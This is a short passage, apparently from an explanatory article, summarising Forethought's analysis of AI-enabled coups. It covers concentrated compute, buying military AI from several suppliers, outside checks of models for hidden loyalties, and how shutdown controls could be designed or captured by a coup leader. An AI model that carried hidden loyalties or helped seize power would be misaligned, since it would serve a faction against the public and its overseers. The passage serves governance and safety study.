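The third route depends most on central computing. If millions of AI workers run in a few buildings, whoever controls those buildings doesn't have to win over millions of people. Competition between several companies helps, but Forethought still sees a serious risk from executives and senior officials who exploit their positions. It recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, that no one person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties.

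Some of the safeguards against rogue AI could make a coup easier. An official who licensed every AI chip could switch off an opponent's computers. A model that accepts every shutdown order will also accept one from a coup leader, perhaps just after refusing to help with the coup. Forethought therefore wants models to follow the law, not just their owners' instructions.

A shutdown could require approval from both the company and a court, but OpenAI's staff have only 30 minutes to respond to an alarm. It would be more practical to let any responsible engineer pause a few agents at once, and to require wider agreement before anyone cuts off a rival's models or restarts the ones that caused the alarm.
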